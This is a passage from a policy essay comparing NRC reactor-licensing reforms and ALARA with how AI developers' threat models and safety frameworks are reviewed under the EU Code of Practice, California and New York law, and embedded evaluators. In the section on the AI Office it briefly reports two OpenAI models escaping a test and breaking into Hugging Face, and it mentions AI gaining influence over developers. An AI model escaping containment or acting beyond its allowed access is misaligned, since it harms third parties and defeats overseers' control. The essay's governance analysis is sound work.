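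An initiating event can be much more frequent than the full accident sequence. Suppose a pump fails once in ten years, and its backup fails one time in 2,000 when needed. The initiating event, the first pump's failure, happens once in ten years, but both pumps fail together only once in 20,000 years. Operating records are usually enough for an applicant to sort events by initiating frequency, while sorting them by sequence frequency requires a risk model of the plant. The NRC chose to sort by initiating frequency because Part 50 doesn't require a full risk assessment and the agency didn't want to add a burden.

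A frequency threshold is practical, but how often an accident starts isn't a good guide to how it ends. The Three Mile Island accident began with a pump failure so common that any threshold would have kept it in the design basis. The harm came from a stuck valve and the operators' response, which can't be predicted from the frequency of pump failures. For Fukushima, a threshold would have depended on someone's estimate of how often a 14-metre tsunami arrives, and a low enough estimate would have justified excluding the tsunami from the design basis.

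The NRC already uses thresholds of this kind for tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes. They work best where there are records of many similar events. The agency expects that the new definition of beyond-design-basis events could let applicants drop events that aren't credible and that no regulation specifically covers. Station blackout and failure to scram would stay because they have their own rules. A newly identified event of that type wouldn't have a rule yet, so applicants could drop it if it weren't considered credible.

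### Alternatives to the criteria

Two new sections, 50.220 and 52.220, would let a company propose its own acceptance criterion in place of a fixed one in the regulations. The company would have to show that its criterion gives reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but it would no longer need an exemption. According to Power Magazine, NRC chairman Ho Nieh called exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear".

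The NRC considered rewriting the prescriptive rules one at a time, but decided that this would take too much work and might disrupt the licences of operating plants. The alternative route keeps every old limit but lets companies bypass them. Applicants would find this familiar, because it extends to the regulations much the same freedom they already have under the SRP.

When an applicant departs from the SRP today, the reviewer compares the alternative with a binding rule. If applicants could also depart from the rule itself, the reviewer would have only the general standard of adequate protection, which contains no numbers. The agency says it would need "broad and flexible guidance" and encourages companies to talk to it before they apply. It would also keep a record of each alternative it approves, with the reasons, so that others could use it. Over time this record would probably become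 a new set of acceptance criteria, built up from individual cases as the first SRP was.

The change to the General Design Criteria is smaller. Departures from them would no longer need a separate exemption, but the NRC says its review of the justification would stay the same. Under this change, NuScale would not have had to argue about whether it needed an exemption from GDC 27, but the staff would still have had to decide whether a reactor that might restart was safe. The exemption request also brought that question to the five commissioners in a public paper, which a paragraph of justification in a long application might not have done.

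### Approving a programme instead of each method

Owners may already make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC. But an owner who departs from the calculation method in the safety analysis report needs a licence amendment, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. When the agency wrote this rule in 1999, it wanted to give owners very little freedom to adopt methods that made their results look better.

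Plant owners have to ask permission to switch to a program that gives a more favourable answer, which discourages some improvements. Suppose an old program gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,950°F and a newer, more accurate one gives 1,850°F. Many owners would keep the old program rather than ask permission to use the better one.

Under the proposed section 50.221, a company could set up a programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The company would check that its software solves the equations correctly, compare the results with experiments, and work out how far off the results could be. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method, the company could change that method without further approval, as long as the new version passed the programme's tests. The NRC points to similar efforts by the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued guidance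 in 2023 on judging the credibility of computer models for medical devices, and by the aviation industry, which is writing its own standard.

The agency rejects a single programme for all models because the physics differs too much between reactors. It sees the greatest benefit for new designs, which start with little operating data and whose models will need updating as data come in. This is a good argument, because a model that improves every year would otherwise need a review every year. But outsiders understand the models for new designs least.

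Reviewers found the weakness in NuScale's steady-state experiments by reading about one particular model. A good programme would require test data to match the accident, but someone inside the company, probably working to a deadline, would have to notice when the data didn't match. The NRC would rely on the company to criticise its own work, and would tend to learn about a mistake after the plant had started using the result.

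A related change would let owners use their risk assessments to show that a modification increases the likelihood of accidents only minimally, if at all. The risk model must cover the modification, and the NRC must have accepted the model in an earlier approved application.

### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

On the same day as the licensing package, the NRC proposed the opposite change for radiation, replacing a duty that depends on judgment with fixed criteria. For decades, its licensees have had to keep doses below numerical limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA. The proposal would delete ALARA and rely on explicit dose limits, caps on exposure over several years, and defined points at which a company must report a dose or add controls.

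Suppose ten workers on a repair job would each receive 2 rem, well below the annual limit of 5, and lead blankets around a pipe would halve the dose. Under ALARA, an inspector would expect the company to use the blankets if they cost a few hundred dollars, but not to buy a million-dollar robot for the same purpose. Reasonable people could disagree about measures priced between those two. Under a fixed limit alone, the company would comply with or without the blankets, and whether it had to do more would depend on where the NRC put the new control points.

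Power Magazine reports that agency officials justified the change by saying that ALARA had led to excessive caution and to "open‑ended, subjective expectations" at very low doses, and that written thresholds would make the treatment of licensees more consistent. Nieh said the aim was to add clarity without reducing safety. The concern about consistency has some merit, because two inspectors can disagree about what is "reasonable."

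The disagreement is partly about biology. ALARA assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. On the usual estimate, 1 rem adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, so the blankets would prevent 0.005 deaths. The executive order calls this no-threshold model flawed and tells the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits". In 2021, the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model, citing the agreement of national and international radiation protection bodies. A 2023 international study of about 310,000 nuclear workers then found that cancer deaths rose with dose, with no sign that the effect disappeared at low doses. The effect of a very small dose is too slight to measure directly, so the scientific argument won't end soon, but the evidence since 2021 hasn't strengthened the order's case.

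Even someone who doubts the model has a reason to keep ALARA in some form, because a limit alone gives a company no reason to reduce doses further once it complies. American reactor workers with a measurable dose receive around 0.1 rem a year on average, a fiftieth of the limit, partly because of ALARA.

The NRC could also have made ALARA less subjective without dropping it. In 1975 it told plants that equipment to reduce their routine releases was worth installing if it cost less than $1,000 for each rem of exposure it spared a person. In 2022 the agency adopted a figure of $5,200 for its own cost-benefit studies. At that price, it would be worth spending up to $52,000 on the ten workers' blankets. An inspector and a company could both do this calculation, and the company would still have to take cheap precautions. Fixing the price per rem looks better than fixing only the dose, because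 it removes most of the argument about what is reasonable and keeps the duty to improve.

### The dispute over the proposals

The two proposals of 1 July seem to contradict each other. The NRC wants fixed numbers for radiation because it says judgment is too vague, but for reactor design it says many fixed numbers are too rigid and wants to judge alternatives case by case. In both cases the agency chose the approach that would require less of companies, which fits Nieh's description of the licensing package, that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". That doesn't make either choice wrong, but it means neither follows from a general view about when criteria work better than judgment.

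Supporters can point to real failures of the present system. The cladding limit shows how slowly a number in a regulation changes, and the bibliography at Vogtle shows how much effort a badly written requirement can waste. Companies have complained for years that the NRC's quality assurance rules, which date from 1970, barely mention software and deter suppliers from other industries. Nieh described the package as "optionality," meaning that nobody would have to give up the old criteria.

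Critics of the executive order worry about the pressure behind these changes. When Trump signed it, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the nuclear industry would fail if safety wasn't the priority. A regulator with a deadline and a national target for new capacity may find it hard to refuse a plausible alternative to the fixed criteria. Optional criteria also let a company choose whichever route is easier for its design, so the average plant could be designed less cautiously even though no rule had been relaxed.

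The proposals would also require more of reviewers than the present system does, because deciding whether a new criterion protects the public equally well takes more expertise and time than checking a result against 2,200°F. Nieh acknowledged that the value of the reforms would depend on the skills of the staff and on how well the agency managed them. Meanwhile, the NRC is reducing the role of its independent advisers. Its March schedule listed a rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". If the rule it announced in November works as described, the committee would still see the unusual alternatives, which most need a second opinion, but someone would have to decide which alternatives are unusual.

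According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, and comments were due by 31 August. That left about six and a half weeks to review more than 550 pages and two dozen guides. A large company can assign a team to this, but a local group or a single academic would have to choose a few parts and hope that the others were sound.

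### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The licensing package appears to have still been pending in early December 2026, after the order's 23 November deadline for final rules. In July, Nieh had hoped to have a final version before the Commission around the end of the year or early in 2027. The radiation proposal, whose comment period began in summer 2026, also appears to have been pending.

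The agency has finished some smaller pieces, such as the October rule on government reactor projects. Under that rule, applicants must still show how an earlier approval by the Department of Energy or the Department of War satisfies NRC regulations, and address anything that has changed, such as the site or the hazards around it. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September on what seems to be a further set of proposed changes to licensing and oversight, for both existing and new plants.

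Until the NRC issues final rules, the 17% limit, the exemption process and ALARA all remain in force. A company planning an application for 2027 has to decide whether to design for the present criteria or the ones it hopes to get. The cautious course is to satisfy the present ones, because the package would leave most of them available. The company would lose some savings, but it wouldn't have to redesign anything if the Commission changed its mind.

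## How AI threat models are reviewed now

Nobody may build a commercial reactor in the United States without the NRC's permission, but an AI developer can release a new model in the United States or the European Union without outside approval. The developer's staff review its threat models first, and its executives decide what to do about the results. Officials and outside evaluators increasingly review the threat models too, but few of these reviewers have the power to stop a release.

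Some of the rules for these reviews cover what a threat model must contain, such as certain scenarios, and others cover how much risk the developer may accept. Many require the developer only to publish a document or notify an official, which it can do on time even if its threat model is poor.

### The developers' own thresholds

Most of the leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on the dangers they watch for and what they will do about them. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or limits on use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote from twelve frameworks in their 2025 versions, including these:

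- OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. One threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it by producing a leap like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months.
- Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.
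- Anthropic required safeguards for its more dangerous models that would leave users "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly helped them cause a catastrophe.

A reviewer could more or less check OpenAI's research threshold by comparing dates. To check the other two, the reviewer would first have to decide what "heightened" or "consistently" meant.

If tests put a model below a threshold, the developer can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm. If the model is above the threshold, the consequences depend on the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes Meta's thresholds as tripwires that could stop a release or further development. Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to decide which safeguards a model needed, and could still release it once those were in place. The decision then depended on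 whether the safeguards were good enough, and the criteria for that were vaguer. None of the twelve frameworks set a numerical standard for safeguards, such as requiring that 99% of attempts to trick the model into ignoring them fail.

Executives usually made the final decision. In OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership was responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", although the board could reverse them.

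A developer can also change its thresholds. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds gave doubling the speed of AI progress as an example, and the company replaced it with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from its February 2026 policy, though it published a long explanation. Without an explanation, outsiders have no reasoning to dispute and must guess whether the company learned something or just wanted more leeway.

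### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and published their reasons for each of the 780 scores along with the wording it was based on.

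| Group of criteria | Range of scores | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical framework that matches the best company's score on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, OpenAI was second with 33%, and Cohere was last.

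Several of the weakest results concern the threat models themselves. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. The best example, in the researchers' view, was xAI's five-step description of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models or committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

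The scores measure what the companies wrote down. A company could score well for having thresholds that are far too high, or badly because it didn't describe its careful internal reviews. Companies also don't always do what they wrote. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The researchers disclosed this, but it is a reason to be careful with that result.

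It is also hard to know how much the scores depend on who gave them. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more checked the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the published scores more consistent but doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree. A rating by the website AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but it gave Meta 5% rather than 21%.

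The study's weighted average also lets a company make up for not defining a risk tolerance with good whistleblower protection. The NRC's acceptance criteria don't allow this kind of trade-off, so a reactor applicant can't make up for overheated fuel with a strong containment. The study is most useful for showing which parts of a threat model are missing, and much less useful for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

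### What a capability threshold leaves out

Ziosi and colleagues compare AI thresholds with limits in older industries. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. That limit covers both the harm and its probability. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so it mainly captures whether the harm is possible.

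The risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well others can defend themselves. If a model can write effective malware, the damage depends on how many criminals use it and how quickly their victims update their software. The risk could double in a year even if the model and its test scores stayed the same. Ten of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 10% or less on monitoring such changes.

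Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often apply their thresholds without a safety margin. This is a serious omission because a test can easily understate what a model can do. Testers may not find the best instructions for the model, and users may later connect the model to tools the testers didn't have.

Some companies avoid the question of absolute risk by looking only at marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline might be the company's previous model, a competitor's model, or the world without the new model. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", so Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government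 to act.

This reasoning can be sound for a single release. If a dangerous recipe is already in every library, one more copy does little harm. But each release can raise the baseline against which the next one is judged. If every new model were allowed to add 10% to the risk from the last one, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

Developers mostly judge each type of risk separately and leave it unclear how the risks add up. A model might pass all three tests for biological weapons, hacking and manipulation while coming just under each threshold. NRC reviewers can add the risk of a railway explosion to that of a factory explosion because both are yearly probabilities of the same kind of damage. Deaths from a pandemic, money lost to hackers and damage to public trust have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make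 the whole model unacceptable. It probably should when the harm is a catastrophe, since a low risk of hacking doesn't make a pandemic any less likely.

### Estimating harm in numbers

Researchers have started to estimate the risk itself. They choose a scenario, break it into steps, and estimate each step without AI. They then use test results and expert opinion to judge how much an AI model changes each estimate. Ziosi and colleagues mention nine such risk models for cyberattacks.

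Here is a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 10 ransomware attacks a year on small companies, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. With an AI model's help, each group makes 15 attacks a year and 10% succeed:

**Without AI: 20 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year**

**With AI: 20 × 15 × 0.10 × $2 million = $60 million a year**

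The model adds $40 million a year. A reviewer can challenge each number much more easily than a claim that the risk is "moderate". But the result depends on the quality of its inputs, and for some dangers there is almost no data. For example, nobody has records of humans losing control of a highly capable AI system on a large scale, so analysts would have to rely mostly on expert opinion.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether to release the model, because someone would still have to decide whether $40 million a year was too much. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that combined severity and probability in this way. xAI gave a fairly definite severity for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but no probability. A reviewer couldn't tell from that figure whether the chance of such an event was one in a million or one in ten.

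### Outside reviewers and their powers

The arrangements for outside review in December 2026 differ mainly in how much they require of the threat model:

| Arrangement | Content of the threat model | Acceptable risk | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Scenarios, risk modelling and estimates | The developer defines it in advance | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
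| California's SB 53 | A list of topics | The developer chooses | Fines, but no approval step |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar list | The developer chooses | Fines, but no approval step |
| White House Accord | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | No published limit | None, as the commitments are voluntary |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on each agreement | No published pass mark | None, but they can publish |

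### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The company has to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Like the SRP, the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to comply with the Act in another way.

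The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code that deals with threat models. A company that signs the Code must follow a structured process to identify risks, including several that the Code specifies. It then develops scenarios for each risk, tests the AI model, builds a risk model from the scenarios, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Some of the tests must be open-ended, since these might reveal unexpected behaviour.

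These criteria do address the content of a threat model, but they are loose. The scenarios have to be "appropriate" in number and detail, and the methods "at least state-of-the-art". The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word. A reviewer could easily establish that a company had written no scenarios for a specified risk, but would find it much harder to show that five scenarios were too few.

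The company defines risk tiers, which are much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The company must also justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, but that fixing it in advance stops them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. Fixing the level is useful, but it constrains companies less than it seems to, because they can update their frameworks as long as they record how and why.

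Unlike most of the developers' frameworks, the Code requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements after testing, tests that understate what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards. Suppose a company's tier for biological risk starts at 80% on a test of fixing failed laboratory experiments, and its new model scores 70%. If its earlier tests had understated what models could do by up to 15 points, the true figure might be 85%, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't give a method to calculate it, so another company might allow 5 points and release the same model.

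If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The company must give the European Commission's AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model before release. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. The last requirement is useful because if a company writes that its argument depends on nobody finding a cheap way to remove the safeguards, anyone with the report can tell when the argument has failed.

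Such an explanation often resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have borrowed this idea. It argues that AI safety cases rest mostly on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model, whereas aircraft engineers also rely on the decisions they made throughout the design. The Code partly meets this criticism, because companies must also run lighter tests during development. But a company that did very little to make its model safe until the final month could probably still write a persuasive report.

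### How the AI Office checks compliance

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

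The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, found that the Office expected companies to have worked out which rules applied to them, prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. It therefore seems to have spent much of this first round checking whether the paperwork existed.

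Security incidents have since given the Office more specific questions to ask. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

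By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are good questions because an incident can test a threat model in a way the company didn't choose. If a company had judged a break-in very unlikely and then had several, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt its other estimates.

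Uuk describes an open letter, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell among others, which points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as test results, which would take staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 for the AI safety unit.

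Those experts assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models. With 36 staff, the Office would have two to seven people per company, and a company may release several models a year. The NRC estimated that the Clinch River review alone needed about eight people for a year.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover topics including the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Outsiders can read these documents, but the law doesn't require a state official to approve them.

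SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of such an incident but doesn't give a probability. Companies therefore have to discuss these risks, but they decide how large a risk to take.

A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a numerical threshold than that it failed to act "as appropriate". But the law makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, since a company must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

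New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a vague criterion for the level of risk. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill that December in exchange for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The Act still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

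### The White House Accord

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

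The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before anyone has to publish the standards. The auditors can use the time to learn how each company works, but until the standards appear, they will have to rely on the company's policies or their own judgment.

Internal controls are also a narrower subject than threat models. An auditor might confirm that the safety team reviewed an AI model, that the right executive signed the decision and that nobody altered the test results. The threat model could still omit the most likely way for the AI model to do harm. Good standards could cover that too, for example by requiring someone outside the development team to challenge the choice of scenarios.

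### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work much more closely with developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

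OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is a clear improvement on the 2025 frameworks. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% on committing to let outsiders publish their findings without interference. The Code of Practice also requires companies to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

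Access matters because some problems can't be seen from outside. A tester who can only type questions into a finished product might find that it refuses to help with a weapon. Someone with inside access could also learn how the company chose its scenarios and whether a worrying test result was left out of the final report.

The evaluators are still not fully independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe earlier "external" audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what it would examine, and could sometimes block bad results. Evaluators still agree on their scope with OpenAI, so part of this problem remains. If the scope covered hacking but not biological weapons, even an excellent report could miss the greater danger.

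Neither company appears to have published a criterion for how much risk is too much. These evaluators can usefully judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims, but two of them could agree that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to release it. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

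## Whether explicit criteria would work for AI threat models

The case for giving reviewers of AI threat models something like the SRP depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers without criteria reach different conclusions about similar threat models, and a confident document persuades them too easily.
2. A regulator can specify in advance what a good threat model contains.
3. Reviewers can compare its results with a limit.
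4. Developers won't just learn to meet the criteria without making their AI models any safer.

People who work on AI oversight disagree about most of this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants precisely defined thresholds and accompanying tests. Feakins and colleagues, writing from the safety engineering tradition, think that turning safety arguments into rigid standards defeats their purpose.

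### Whether reviewers need criteria

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked experienced underwriters to price the same cases independently, as they would in their ordinary work. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. Reviewers of AI threat models have much less experience, and they mostly read documents by companies that want a particular answer.

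Without criteria, reviewers also have to work out what a threat model should contain while reading one. A report with forty careful pages on biological weapons can seem thorough, and a reviewer may not notice that the developer never considered what a thief could do with a copy of the model.

Giving reviewers the same criteria doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In 2014, the organisers of the AI conference now called NeurIPS had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, although both were judging the same qualities, such as originality and significance. No one seems to have tested whether two teams of NRC reviewers would agree about the same safety analysis.

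Criteria should help more when they concern things a reviewer can find or count, such as whether the document has a scenario for a stolen model. An AI regulator could test this with little effort by deleting a few important scenarios from one threat model and seeing whether reviewers with a checklist notice the gaps more often than reviewers without one. Until someone does that, the first premise is plausible but unproven.

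### Specifying the contents

Some of a threat model's contents are easy to specify because so many developers leave them out. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Hastings-Woodhouse looked for rules or company policies that clearly defined both the capabilities a developer must report and the tests for detecting them, and found none. A reviewer wouldn't need much expertise to notice a missing list or test.

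The difficulty is knowing what to list. A reactor has one purpose and a fixed set of equipment, whereas an AI model's abilities depend partly on its instructions and the tools people connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. A list written in 2023 would probably have included criminals misusing a model, but not a model breaking into another company during a test, which has since happened.

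NRC staff deal with a similar problem by grouping accidents by their effects and requiring a systematic search for causes. This would work fairly well for cyberattacks, whose effects are familiar: stolen data, halted services and damaged equipment. MITRE, an American nonprofit, keeps a public catalogue of methods attackers have used, which a developer could search for causes. If a model found an unfamiliar way into a hospital's network, the analysis of what happens when the hospital loses its records would still apply.

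Explicit criteria would work less well for harms with no historical record, such as an AI system that gradually gains influence over its developer's decisions. A regulator could require the developer to search for such scenarios and document the search, but couldn't specify what the developer should find.

### Criteria with no regulation beneath them

Each acceptance criterion in the SRP is based on a regulation, such as GDC 10 for the fuel limits. AI law mostly lacks rules like this, between a general duty and a specific limit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is about as general as "adequate protection". An official who decided that at most 5% of attempted attacks may succeed would have no intermediate rule to justify the 5%.

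In the United States, the nearest substitute for a rule is the developer's own safety framework, because California law requires the developer to follow it. A reviewer could treat each commitment in the framework as a rule and check how the developer meets it. But the developer can rewrite a commitment that becomes inconvenient.

The first SRP also grew out of individual decisions, as a defender of criteria could point out, but the staff who made them worked for an agency that could refuse a permit, and they had the General Design Criteria from 1971. AI reviewers have published few decisions of any kind. The objection is therefore strong against numerical limits but much weaker against criteria for coverage and method, because nobody needs a settled view of acceptable risk to require a company to report all its test runs.

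### Limits without accident records

Reactor engineers can count pump failures, but there are very few records of catastrophic harm from AI. A developer would therefore find it very hard to show that its model met a frequency limit, such as one catastrophe in a million years.

A limit can also be based on what a model can do instead of a frequency. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Reviewers could test for either ability, but they would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much security makes a target "hardened".

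While testing Astra before release, OpenAI wrote that the early results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, so it stepped up its testing of safeguards. Reactor analysts treat uncertain inputs similarly, by assuming the less favourable value.

### An attacker that the regulator defines

The nuclear rule that most resembles an AI threat model is about terrorists rather than accidents. The owner of a plant has to defend it against the design basis threat, a hypothetical attack that the NRC describes in its regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The NRC specifies what the attackers can do, and the owner has to show that the plant's guards and barriers would stop them. The regulation gives no estimate of how often such an attack might happen.

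The public version describes the threat only in general terms. The attackers are well trained and willing to die, they may come in several groups, and an employee may help them. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and other details are in nonpublic documents. Owners don't have to defend against an enemy state, and the Commission limits the threat to what a private guard force could reasonably face.

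The law requires the NRC to test each plant's defences with a mock attack at least every three years. A trained team studies the site, makes a plan, and tries to reach the equipment that keeps the core cool. Because the team chooses its own plan, it may exploit a weakness that the owner overlooked, so this test handles an adversary who adapts much better than a fixed list of attacks does.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has criticised both the tests and the way the NRC sets the threat. In 2003 it found that plants had brought in extra guards or barriers for the exercises, and that the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. The NRC has since improved the tests, but GAO reported in 2006 that guards at one plant might have learned about the mock attack beforehand.

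GAO also examined how, after the attacks of September 2001, the NRC had strengthened the written threat that owners had to defend against. It thought the process was generally logical, but the staff who assessed the threat had changed some of their recommendations, including those on certain weapons, after the industry objected. The NRC attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence. GAO replied that the staff appeared to have considered what the industry thought was feasible to defend against, not only what terrorists could do. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments. The commissioners had no written criteria for how large to make the threat, so GAO also recommended that they adopt explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force should have to face.

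An AI regulator could set a similar threat, such as five people with ordinary computing experience who have a month and $10,000. Testers with those resources would try to use the AI model to break into a test network. Developers couldn't choose an unrealistically weak attacker, and reviewers could compare companies' models.

The comparison is weaker for defence. A reactor's owner guards its own site, but an AI developer can't improve the security of every hospital that someone might attack with its model. The test would therefore have to cover the developer's safeguards, including how quickly the company detects and stops misuse. Someone who stole the model could remove those safeguards, so theft would need a separate analysis. The regulator would also face the problem GAO described, because companies would have strong views about whether the test should assume attackers have $10,000 or $1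 million.

### Limits that last only months

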